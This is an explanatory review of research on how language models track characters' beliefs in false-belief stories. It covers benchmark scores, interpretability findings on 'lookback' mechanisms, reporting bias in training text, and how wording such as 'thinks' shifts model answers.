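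In three other stories, Adu leaves a flower somewhere and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room. The versions differ in how Adu could learn where the flower is now:

- Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, so Adu can see it when he returns.
- Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, so Adu can again see it.
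- Lin moves the flower from inside the chest to inside the suitcase, but phones Adu to tell him, and Adu believes him.

Each score in the table is an average over two questions per story, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model got full marks only if both its answer and its explanation were right, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself when asked why.

| | See-through shoe box | Bag to aquarium | Top of chest to top of suitcase | Phone call |
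|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The models with reasoning mostly solved the shoe-box story without the sentence that helped GPT-4. But none of them inferred that Adu would see the flower on the suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest because he did not know about the move. Adu doesn't need to know about the move to find the flower, because he can see where it is now.

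de Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the room. Another possibility is that the models recognised the plot of the Sally-Anne test and gave its usual answer. The phone-call story makes this less likely as a full explanation. It has the same plot, and even the same closing sentence about Adu not knowing what happened while he was away, yet the models with reasoning all answered correctly. They changed their answer when the text described how Adu found out, but not when they had to infer that he would see the flower for himself.

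A direct test would add a sentence such as "Adu sees the flower on the suitcase" and compare the scores, but the retest did not do this. It also used only one story of each type. Because it had no human participants, it is not certain that people would find the intended answers obvious.

In another story, Jake puts toys in a box himself and then writes "Nike shoes" on it. Claude without reasoning wrongly answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and said the label would override his memory. When asked only "Why?", it reversed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there, so it could make the inference but had not used it the first time.

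Models credit a character with too little knowledge in the flower errors, but credit Sally with too much in the cupboard error in the milk story. Results from 2025 by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reprint, show the same contrast. On reworded ToMi stories, GPT-4o answered 38.5% of false-belief questions and 80.5% of true-belief questions correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. A model can therefore answer every false-belief question correctly partly because it assumes too often that characters have missed something. A test without true-belief questions would not reveal this.

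### Changes that the story describes

If models fail because stories leave out changes, describing the changes should help. *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nickel, Schrewe and Flek, 2024) includes stories in which something changes by itself. In one, Charlie buys green mangos in an opaque box. The text explains that green mangos ripen and turn red after a few days, and that Charlie does not know this. To say what Charlie thinks is in the box, a model has to reason from his mistaken belief that mangos stay green.

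The table shows how often four open models answered correctly in these stories and in three other types. Guessing between the two objects or places in each story would score about 50%.

| | Llama 2 70B | Vicuna 33B | Mixtral 8x7B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complication | 73% | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Transparent container | 73% | 54% | 71% | 73% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 68% | 51% | 50% | 70% |
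| Automatic change | 54% | 39% | 49% | 46% |

All four models did worst on the automatic changes, even though the text described the process. Nickel and colleagues suggest that the model has to infer that the character has an assumption about how the world changes, that the character will apply it, and what it predicts. A description of how mangos ripen doesn't supply these inferences. This is a problem for the idea that omission alone causes the failures, because a story can state the relevant fact and still leave the model to infer how a character's view of it differs.

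The result is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the percentages come from only five stories about automatic changes, with 16 questions each. The scores combine questions about what is really in the container with questions about beliefs, so a model may simply have failed to work out that the mangos were now red. A general rule about ripening also does not state that these particular mangos have turned red. The study had no matching version without the rule, so it cannot show whether including the rule helped.

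The prompt also told the models that characters do not see objects or labels unless the story says they do. This discourages the inference that GPT-4 failed to make about Anna, which is one reason not to compare the two studies' transparent-container scores. The four models are also much weaker than current ones.

### How a model looks up a belief

The experiments so far compare a model's answers, but *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside a model as it answers. The paper mainly studies Llama 3 70B, using very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

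A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every word, and a mechanism called attention lets it copy information from earlier words to later ones. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama reached the answer "coffee" in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
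2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels "second character" and "second container" next to the label "second drink". This links Carla, the cup and the coffee.
3. When it reaches the question, it carries the labels for Carla and the cup forward to the position where it will write the answer. It looks back for a drink with matching labels and retrieves "second drink".
4. It then uses "second drink" to look back again, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

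They call each of these retrievals a lookback. The model stores one copy of a label beside information it may need and carries another copy forward, then finds the information by matching the two. This is useful because the model processes the story before the question.

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories and copied its internal numbers from the second run into the original. In the second story, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. If the numbers at the answer position contained the word "tea", copying them should change the original answer from "coffee" to "tea". This happened when they copied from the late layers, after layer 56 of 80. But when they copied from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This is because these layers contain only the label "first drink", which leads to Carla's tea in the second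 story but to Bob's beer in the original. A model that had simply memorised likely answers would probably not make this error.

Now suppose the question is what Bob believes the cup contains. Bob is the first character and the cup is the second container, so no drink has both labels, and the correct answer is "unknown". If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the answer becomes "coffee". The model handles this with a third kind of lookback:

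1. At the sentence about who can observe whom, it forms a label for that relationship.
2. It keeps one copy there and carries another forward to the words of the question.
3. The two copies match somewhere between layers 24 and 31, and the model retrieves information that lets it treat Bob as aware of what Carla did.

Exactly what the model retrieves is not settled. Prakash and colleagues think it is Carla's label, which would let a question about Bob lead to the drink that Carla poured. When they prevented the sentence about observing from drawing on earlier sentences, the effect weakened. This fits their idea, but each story had only two characters, so they could not rule out other possibilities.

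### What this implies when nobody mentions seeing

The model did not have to guess who saw what, even in the sparse-looking restaurant stories that lack a sentence about observing. Its instructions included the rule that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or being able to observe it, and required the answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. Without those instructions, a reader might well assume that two people working together in a restaurant can see each other. The experiment therefore shows how a model uses information about who can see what, not how it infers that information from a story.

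In the milk story, the model would have to get that information from the fact that Sally takes the rubbish out. It might form the same kind of label from this clue as it does from "Carla cannot observe Bob's actions", or it might form no such label and answer from the milk's latest location. Both possibilities are guesses, because the lookback experiments did not include stories with such clues. The restaurant stories also contain nothing like Anne's move. Each container is filled once, so a character can lack a belief about it but cannot have an outdated one. Prakash and colleagues found signs of similar lookbacks in BigToM, a benchmark with more varied stories and false beliefs, but they could not repeat all their experiments on it and call this evidence preliminary.

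Mentioning who can see whom doesn't always make a question easier. On the restaurant stories, Llama 3 70B answered 95% of questions correctly without such sentences and 92% with them, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72% to 31%. The added sentences change some of the correct answers, so the two versions are not a true minimal pair. But the results fit the mechanism, in which each added sentence gives the model one more thing to look up, and smaller models may be worse at combining the steps.

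### When the story is unclear to people too

An inference can also seem missing because the test's authors assumed something that readers do not. In ToMi's story about Ethan and the pantry, for example, a model that gave the same answer as most people would lose marks for a sensible reading.

Sclar and colleagues made their corrected version while developing a belief-tracking method called SymbolicToM. After every sentence that gives an object's location or describes a move, a program adds a sentence stating where the container is. Some of the original stories made the container's location clear later, but only by chance. Sclar and colleagues also corrected second-order questions that had the wrong official answer.

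The added sentences resemble those in the transparent-container experiment, but they state a location instead of a perception. The main results compare models with and without SymbolicToM and do not isolate the effect of the added sentences, so they do not show how many earlier errors came from the ambiguity. Scores on the original ToMi probably mix such errors with real failures to track beliefs.

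Even the corrected stories depend on the convention that anyone in a place sees everything that happens there. Sclar and colleagues point out that this works for a room but not for a large place, since Anne doesn't witness everything that happens in the USA just by being there. A sentence that gives someone's location therefore tells the reader what that person saw only if the reader also knows how far the person can see.

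### Remembering what a character used to believe

Models can also lose track of a belief after the character has changed their mind. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested this with conversations between two characters played by a language model. In one, Alex wants a table at a restaurant and assumes that same-day booking is possible. Partway through, the manager, Ben, tells Alex that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The model then answers a multiple-choice question with four options about what Alex believed before the change, what Alex believes now, or when the belief changed.

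Six models averaged 64% on current beliefs and 68% on when the change happened, but only 28% on earlier beliefs, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They also scored lower on earlier beliefs than on false beliefs, where they averaged 45%. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 71% on current beliefs and 41% on earlier ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 12% on earlier beliefs, which is well below chance, so it was systematically choosing wrong options. In the example about Alex, one of the wrong options is what Alex believes after the change.

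Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias in human memory, where newer information makes older information harder to recall. The same weakness could cause errors in false-belief stories. To answer "the fridge", a model has to recall where the milk was before the move, even though the text has since given a newer location. A model could correctly conclude that Sally was outside and saw nothing, and still answer "the cupboard" because that location came last, so adding a sentence about where Sally is would not fix the error.

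It is less certain how complete the conversations are. The language model playing each character wrote the character's thoughts before each remark, and the other character could not see them. The paper does not make clear whether the six tested models could read these thoughts or only the spoken words. A language model checked that every question could be answered from the conversation, but no people took the test, and some of the 340 questions about earlier beliefs may not be answerable from the conversation. The six models are also fairly old or small, and none is a reasoning model, so the results may not hold for models that can go back over a conversation before answering.

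## How reporting bias in training text could cause the failure

Text leaves out the obvious, and early language models reproduced this distortion. It is much less certain that this is why models lose track of what characters know. Sap and colleagues speculated in 2022 that it was, but the closest experiment concerns picture captions. Some models trained only on text also do predict what a character with a false belief will do.

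### Two kinds of omission

The milk story, which the model receives in its prompt, never says that Sally is outside and cannot see the kitchen. The reporting-bias explanation concerns similar omissions in the training text. It proposes that writers leave such facts out, so the model rarely saw a sentence linking "she took the rubbish out" to "she did not see what happened in the kitchen".

People fill the gaps in the same sparse stories, so an omission in the prompt cannot by itself explain a model's error. The model may never have learned the link needed to fill the gap, because its training text seldom stated it. The inference may be hard to compute, however many examples the model has seen. Or the model may have learned the link but fail to use it, as when a model answers that Mary does not know about the mouldy chips and then predicts that she will report them.

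GPT-4 improved when a story stated the missing fact, that Anna recognised what was in the container, but any of the three possibilities could explain the improvement. To show that training text is responsible, researchers would need to compare models trained on different text, or at least show that models' errors match what their training text leaves out.

### How far text departs from the world

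Gordon and Van Durme found several more mismatches like the one between "murdered" and "breathed".

| | Mentions in text | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's eyes / someone's spleen | 18,455,030 / 47,216 | nearly everyone has both |
| "Won the race" / "lost the race" | 66,011 / 10,430 | most races have at least as many losers as winners |
| Plane crash / motorcycle crash | 603,933 / 269,158 | 83 / 101,474 crashes in the US in 2006 |

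"Was late" also appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

Gordon and Van Durme describe another pattern that is closer to the problem with beliefs. When one fact normally implies another, writers tend to state only the first, unless the implication fails. A writer is unlikely to mention that a Canadian citizen was born in Canada, but may well write "an Egyptian-born Canadian".

If writers treat perception the same way, they will leave out that Sally missed the move and mention the rare occasions when someone outside a room sees what happens in it. A program that assumed things happen as often as text mentions them could then overestimate how much absent people know. This is an extrapolation, because Gordon and Van Durme counted actions, outcomes and properties, not what people see or know.

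### Whether models copy the distortion

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated these comparisons with the early language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is" and compared the scores for verbs such as "breathing" and "dying" with how often people do these things in a lifetime.

The models partly corrected the bias. They gave some probability to every action, including those missing from the text counts, and estimated blinking and eating better than the counts did. But they overrated rare events such as dying, sometimes by more than the text did. On a measure of distance from the real frequencies, where zero is a perfect match, the raw counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. The models' predictions about outcomes were also mixed: after "The man turned on the faucet",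 one continued with water running in a steady stream and another with a fire breaking out.

Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, though, and people seldom mention that someone is breathing. The model's score for the next word is therefore not really an estimate of how often something happens. Asking the model what is typical is a fairer test.

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) studied reporting bias in colours. They asked people how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours, and had 14 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". In Google's digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers also name a colour less often when readers can guess it. A colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour,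 such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts.

The models' colour rankings correlated more strongly with the word counts (about 0.63 on average) than with people's judgements (about 0.42). On average, the models also agreed with people slightly less than the raw counts did. Paik and colleagues report this as amplifying the bias by 5.23% for objects with one typical colour and 6.26% for objects with two to four. For objects that can be any colour, the models reduced the bias by 0.21%. These averages include some weak models. The best version of RoBERTa agreed with people more than the counts did for all three kinds of object, so some of the reported amplification may be due to poor performance.

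### Whether larger models overcome it

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) applied the colour test to much larger models. The table shows how often each source gave the right colour for objects with one typical colour.

| Source | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from Google's books | – | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% |
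| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, smallest | about 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 80.8% |

The largest models did almost twice as well as the word counts. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers that were closer to people's judgements and slightly less correlated with the counts. Liu and colleagues conclude that very large models can overcome at least a basic type of reporting bias, contrary to earlier work that had found no benefit from size.

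The GPT-3 and PaLM scores come from prompts with five answered examples. Without those examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 71.2% and the largest PaLM 53.0%. The counts cover only phrases of two or three words. The training text may well state somewhere that bananas are yellow, and a larger model may be better at remembering it. In that case, the model would be recalling a rare statement instead of inferring something that nobody wrote.

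A single sentence can teach a model that bananas are yellow, because that is true in every story. But whether Sally saw the milk move, and so where she believes it is, depends on the particular story. The training text can at most supply a general rule, which the model then has to apply. Xu and colleagues, who developed EnigmaToM, nevertheless guess that larger models also cope better with reporting bias in theory-of-mind stories.

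### The argument about theory of mind

Sap and colleagues proposed their explanation after testing GPT-3 on 1,861 ToMi questions, each with two possible answers. The largest version answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly but only 55–60% of the questions about what characters think. Smaller versions did not get above 55% on those.

GPT-3 also tended to name the object's most recent location. In one story, James leaves a playroom, and Jackson then moves some beans from a treasure chest to a pantry. GPT-3 answered that James would look for them in the pantry. This tendency probably explains why GPT-3 did best on true-belief questions with four answered examples in the prompt, and worse with more.

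To explain the low scores, Sap and colleagues point to what they call static text, meaning documents for a general audience, such as news articles, books and Wikipedia pages. They argue that such text has four limitations:

1. **It omits common knowledge.** This is reporting bias.
2. **It does not show why the writer chose these words.** If someone says that Taylor lives "somewhere in the U.S.", a listener infers that the speaker does not know or does not want to say exactly where. The inference depends on what the speaker could have said instead, and a model sees only the words that the speaker used.
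3. **It contains no reaction from the reader.** In a conversation, a listener who looks confused will get an explanation. Without this feedback, a model learns from all texts as if readers found them equally easy to understand.
4. **It usually follows one protagonist.** Writers are more likely to describe the main character's thoughts, and may only mention the others in passing.

Applied to the milk story, the argument is that writers rarely say what Sally missed, no confused reader ever makes them add it, and a model cannot tell that they left it out because it was obvious. If the story is mainly about Anne, writers have even less reason to describe what Sally thinks.

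The ToMi results are consistent with this argument but do not test it. A tendency to name the latest location would lower a model's scores even if it had learned all it needed about absence and seeing. Sap and colleagues also used the original ToMi, in which container locations are unclear. Giving GPT-3 more than four answered examples barely helped, although up to 24 were available. If the model had only lacked exposure to such cases, two dozen examples might have helped, but they gave only the answers, not the inference behind them.

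Some separate evidence about protagonists comes from SocialIQa, a benchmark about everyday social situations. GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the person who acts than on questions about other people. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children. Asked what Tracey will want to do next, GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which fits Aubrey. But the questions about the person who acts may simply be easier, because they also cover different topics, such as what that person needed to do beforehand.

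### The nearest causal test

The strongest evidence that omissions in training data limit what a model learns comes from models that combine images and text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that people who caption pictures rarely say where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after. Someone at a match writes "at the game today!", not "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field".

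To measure this, they searched large caption collections for words such as "left of" and "before", then read 100 matching captions for each kind of information and counted how many expressed it. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The table gives their estimates for LAION, the collection of two billion captions used to train the open version of CLIP, and the range of scores across five model sizes.

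| Information | Share of captions | CLIP's score | Guessing | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% | none |
| Number | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% | slow improvement |
| Absence | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% | very slight improvement |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% | none |

The trends come from 32 versions of CLIP with different sizes and amounts of training. CLIP improved most at counting, the information that captions mention most often. This fits the hypothesis, although the counting images came from LAION, so CLIP may have seen them in training. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help overall, which suggests the omissions are not limited to English speakers.

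Several newer models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position and 97% on before and after, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.4% on position. Their makers do not publish the training data, so the cause could be more of the information that captions usually omit, greater size or something else. The flat trends therefore show only that more of the same captions did not help CLIP, and a larger model might still learn these things.

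Kamath and colleagues then had people caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an existing caption collection, only two captions expressed absence and two expressed a before-or-after relation. When the instructions asked for this information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. This suggests that people leave these facts out by default even though they can easily supply them.

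In the final experiment, Kamath and colleagues further trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training it instead on the same number of ordinary examples, about 7% of which involved counting, raised the score only to 50.7%. This is causal evidence, because the researchers chose the training examples. But the difference between the two results amounts to about 19 of the 507 test questions, and the experiment covered only counting. The extra counting examples also came from an existing dataset, not from the new captions, and nobody trained a model from scratch on captions with the omissions filled in.

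### Why captions are not like stories

The result does not carry over directly to beliefs in text, because a captioned image still contains the facts its caption omits. If the caption for a picture of a cat beside a dog omits which is on the left, the image still shows it, and the model lacks only the words for it. A model that learns from text has no image to show that Sally is standing by the bins when the story leaves this out.

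Omitted information about beliefs is also harder to measure than omitted information about position. A program can search captions for a phrase like "left of", so Kamath and colleagues could estimate how often captions mention position. What Sally knows follows from several sentences, and writers can express it in many ways, so an equivalent count for beliefs would require someone to read each story and work out who saw what.

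Stories should be better training material than captions in one respect, because a character's later actions can reveal a belief that the story left unstated. A caption ends after a few words, so no later text makes up for what it leaves out.

### What stories can teach indirectly

Fiction is full of people acting on false beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he wrongly thinks Juliet is dead. In another story, a woman locks a letter in her desk, her brother steals it while she is out, and she comes back and unlocks the desk. The writer doesn't have to explain that she missed the theft. A model will predict the next words better if it expects her to go to the desk, so training can reward the right inference even when the text never states it.

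Writers also reveal obvious facts without stating them. Gordon and Van Durme give the examples "Both my legs hurt", which implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "Sally was surprised to find the fridge empty" implies that she had expected something to be there.

Small models may be unable to use such hints. When Shwartz and Choi added statements about failed expectations to a test of cause and effect, scores usually fell. One model rated as plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. It had learned to associate onions with watering eyes, but not how negation changes the meaning of a sentence. Sentences about what someone did not see or know could cause similar errors.

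Better evidence that models learn part of the link from text comes from OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers released versions saved at different points in training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested them on stories like the Sally-Anne test. In one, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is gone. The story ends with "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers checked whether the model gave "garage" or "fridge" the higher probability. They also checked that the stories were not in the training data.

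The table shows the scores after the models had learned from general text but before their makers trained them to follow instructions.

| Parameters | Character missed the move | Character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 75% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always chose the object's real location. The 32-billion-parameter model usually distinguished the two cases, although its scores changed when the final sentence stated what David thinks. A large model can therefore learn from general text that someone who was away will look for an object in its old place. But these stories are less sparse than the milk story, because they state that David "is gone".

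In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), Rivière, Jones and Trott found that both model size and the amount of training text matter. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved late in training, while the smallest did not, despite plenty of text. Models from the Pythia family, trained on roughly a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size.

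More training text of the same kind helped, which suggests that the text conveys the link at least sometimes. A weaker version of the reporting-bias explanation still fits: if writers rarely make the link clear, a model should need a lot of text to learn it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 mastered basic grammar within the first 1% of its training text, but needed about 12.5% to do better than chance on false beliefs. However, a complicated inference would also take longer to learn than grammar, even if writers always spelled it out.

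Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, suggest that to solve these stories, a model may have to represent the whole situation and each character's beliefs about it, which they suspect is hard to learn from word patterns. Some errors support this view. When Rivière and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter model who had put the object in its first location, it tended to name the character who had moved it later. Reporting bias is unlikely to explain this error, because the story states who first put the object there.

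The SimpleToM results also limit what reporting bias can explain. Recent models can usually tell that Mary does not know about the mouldy chips, so they have learned to make this inference, whether from ordinary text or later training. Reporting bias might still contribute to their errors about what she will do. Writers usually go straight from the situation to the action without stating what the character knows, and a model may learn to skip that step too. This is a guess, and it differs from the original claim that models lack the knowledge.

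### An experiment that would settle it

The direct test is to change what the training text omits and keep everything else the same. Researchers already use this kind of comparison, called a data ablation, for other purposes. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open collection of three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), describes training models of the same design on different versions of a dataset and comparing the results.

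For beliefs, one could take a large collection of ordinary stories and train a model on each of three versions:

- the original stories
- the same stories with the missing states written out, such as "Sally was outside and could not see the kitchen"
- the same stories with equally long additions about something else, such as the weather or the furniture

All three models would then take the same test on new, sparse stories without added sentences. If reporting bias causes the failure, the model trained on the missing states should do clearly better than the other two. If it does no better than the model trained on the furniture sentences, the omissions probably matter little. The test would need characters who saw the change as well as characters who missed it. It should also include questions about actions, to show whether the model can use the link or only state it.

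Model size is a practical problem. The ablations in *Dolma* use models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on at most 150 billion tokens. The smallest OLMo 2 model, which is about that size, failed the false-belief stories even after far more training. An improvement in such a small model would be strong evidence for the reporting-bias explanation, but a failure could mean only that the model was too small. Continuing to train an existing model of 7 billion parameters or more on each version would take less compute than training one from scratch, but the model would already have learned from ordinary text.

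Someone also has to write the missing states. If a stronger language model wrote them, any improvement might come from imitating that model's general reasoning rather than from the added states. People could write them, as in the caption study, or a program could generate stories and track every character's location and view, as ToMi's program does. Generated stories are less varied, so a model might learn their pattern without learning anything about real stories.

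No experiment of this kind on beliefs seems to have been published, but researchers have suggested related ones. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) proposes comparing models trained on different kinds of text, such as mostly dialogue, to see which kinds matter most for reasoning about minds. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call for training on text without stories in the usual false-belief format, to show how much models depend on having seen it. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of omitted states, because dialogue differs from other text in many ways, and removing the standard stories does not fill in what the remaining ones leave out.

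## What models learn from words such as "thinks"

The last few words of a false-belief story can affect a language model's answer more than what the character saw. When a story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" instead of "David goes to get the wine from the", many models favour the wine's old location, even if David watched someone move it. People show a similar tendency. Models learn it from general text, before anyone trains them to follow instructions, but no experiment has shown which features of the text produce it.

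### Two ways to ask about a belief

Three studies from 2026 use the same 192 passages, which come from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* There are 12 scenarios, including the one in which David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each scenario has 16 versions, which differ in four ways:

- whether David sees Marta move the wine
- whether the last sentence refers to his belief openly ("David thinks the wine is in the") or indirectly ("David goes to get the wine from the")
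- which location the text mentions first
- which location the text mentions last

Every version names each location twice, so a model gains nothing by choosing the more frequent one.

Researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two locations as the next word by calculating the log-odds:

log-odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

A positive value means that the model gives the original location a higher probability than the new one, and a negative value means the reverse. If "garage" has a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the odds are three to one and the log-odds are about 1.1. The other 0.60 is spread over other words and doesn't affect the measure. The model is right if the log-odds are positive when David missed the move and negative when he saw it, so a model that always gives the same location the higher probability scores 50%.

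Log-odds can also show differences that can't be seen from accuracy alone. Suppose a model's log-odds are −3 when David saw the move and −1 when he missed it. The shift is in the right direction, so the model is sensitive to what David saw, but it still gets the false-belief version wrong.

### 41 models compared with people

Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models with between 14 million and 32 billion parameters. Only 14 were sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in 2022.

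Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 8 points to accuracy. With model size accounted for, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) clearly predicted accuracy. But the largest models were not the most accurate. Trott and colleagues also tested seven other models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character saw, but the best scored only 73.4%.

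The human score depends on which participants are included. In the original experiment, 1,156 people each read one passage and completed its last sentence. The researchers excluded 513 of them for wrongly answering a question about where the object was at the start or end, and a few others for other reasons, leaving 613. Across all participants, accuracy was 55.8%. Among everyone who completed the sentence with one of the two locations, it was 73.1%, slightly below the best models.

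Most of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither location, which suggests that the people who gave them were not paying attention. The 82.7% is therefore probably a better estimate for attentive readers. But GPT-3's score includes the 14% of passages on which it failed at least one of the same checks, so the gap of about eight points comes from a comparison in which only the people were screened.

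In a second comparison, which does not depend on average accuracy, Trott and colleagues used each model's log-odds to predict people's answers. Adding whether David saw the move improved the predictions for every model, so the models had not captured everything that guided people. Even the best model's log-odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages.

Trott and colleagues conclude that human reasoning about beliefs may depend on more than the statistics of language. Alternatively, these models may not have learned everything the text could teach them. The stronger models in Ackerman's game almost always reported a player's belief correctly when asked directly. But they have had a lot of further training, so their success does not show what general text alone can teach.

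### Why "thinks" suggests a false belief

GPT-3 tended to favour the original location after "thinks" and the new one after "goes to get". Trott and colleagues found the same difference on average across their 41 models, and it was larger in bigger models. They then found it in people's answers. "Thinks" affected people about as much as it affected the average model, whereas what the character saw affected people more than it affected any model.

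In *The Role of Input in Discovering Presupposition Triggers*, Dudley (2017) explains that "know" and "think" both express belief, but "know" can report only true beliefs. Someone who is certain that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", so saying "Alex thinks" instead hints that Bo may not have gone. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. If writers choose their verbs this way, a model could learn to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs.

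This association would itself be a product of reporting bias. When the wine is in the fridge and everyone knows it, a writer has little reason to add that David thinks so, but more reason to mention a belief that turns out to be wrong.

However, none of the three studies counted how often "thinks" introduces a false belief in training text, and the word has other uses. *I think that's enough* (de Marneffe and Elsner, 2015) found that verbs like "think" rarely report beliefs in speech to children. For example, "I think that's enough" is usually a way of telling a child to stop. Text on the web may be different. OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers could check by counting how often "thinks" introduces a false belief in a sample.

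The indirect wording, "goes to get the wine from the", may also favour the wine's real location, because people in stories usually find what they go to get. The studies compare the two wordings only with each other, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from "thinks".

### Better on false beliefs, worse on true ones

In their March 2026 study, Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the OLMo 2 models with "thinks". The table shows these scores alongside those for "goes to get". All were measured at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text. Each percentage comes from 48 passages.

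| Parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

In the three larger models, "thinks" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, a pattern Kouwenhoven and colleagues call a crossover. The 13-billion-parameter model would score almost perfectly on a test that contained only false beliefs and always used "thinks", but it got 81% of the true-belief passages with that wording wrong.

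"Thinks" also seems to make this model less responsive to what David saw. With "goes to get", it chose the original location in 54% of the passages when he missed the move and 10% when he saw it, a difference of 44 points. With "thinks", the figures were 94% and 81%, a difference of 13 points. The 32-billion-parameter model's difference also shrank, from 58 points to 33. The shrinkage may partly be because the scores for false beliefs were already close to 100%. The 7-billion-parameter model's difference grew from 4 points to 25, because with "goes to get" it almost never chose the original location.

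The true-belief passages state that David watches Marta move the wine, so these errors cannot come from an unstated fact about who saw what, as an error in the milk story might. The wording of the question can determine a model's answer even when the passage states what the character saw.

The crossover also appeared across the full set of 17 models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. In the statistical analysis, changing "thinks" to "goes to get" multiplied the odds of a correct answer on true beliefs, relative to false ones, by about eight. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, a trade-off that overall accuracy can hide.

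Averaged over all four conditions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 64%, less than the 74.5% that Trott and colleagues measured. They tested the released version, which had a further stage of training, and the two studies also calculated word probabilities slightly differently. It is not clear whether these differences account for the whole gap.

### When the belief is the user's own

Belief words do not always make models expect a mistake. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?". The answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models' accuracy was 28 points lower on average when X was false. The gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points higher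 when X was false.

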